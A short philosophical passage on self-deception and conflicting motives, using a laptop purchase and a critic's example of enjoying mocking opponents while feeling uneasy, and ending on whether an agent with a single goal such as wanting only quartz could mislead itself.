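It is less clear whether the person as a whole has made a mistake. If he would buy the laptop anyway after learning that it helps nobody, he has only given himself a false excuse. If he would put it back, he has done something he would reject by his own standard. The strength of the two motives doesn't determine which he would do. One critic of Turner gives the example of someone who loves mocking people on the other side of a dispute but feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger, but the unease may be what remains after he thinks it over.

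An agent whose motives all agreed couldn't mislead itself in this way. But conflicting motives also help people notice their mistakes, and an agent that wanted only quartz would have no second motive to make it uneasy.
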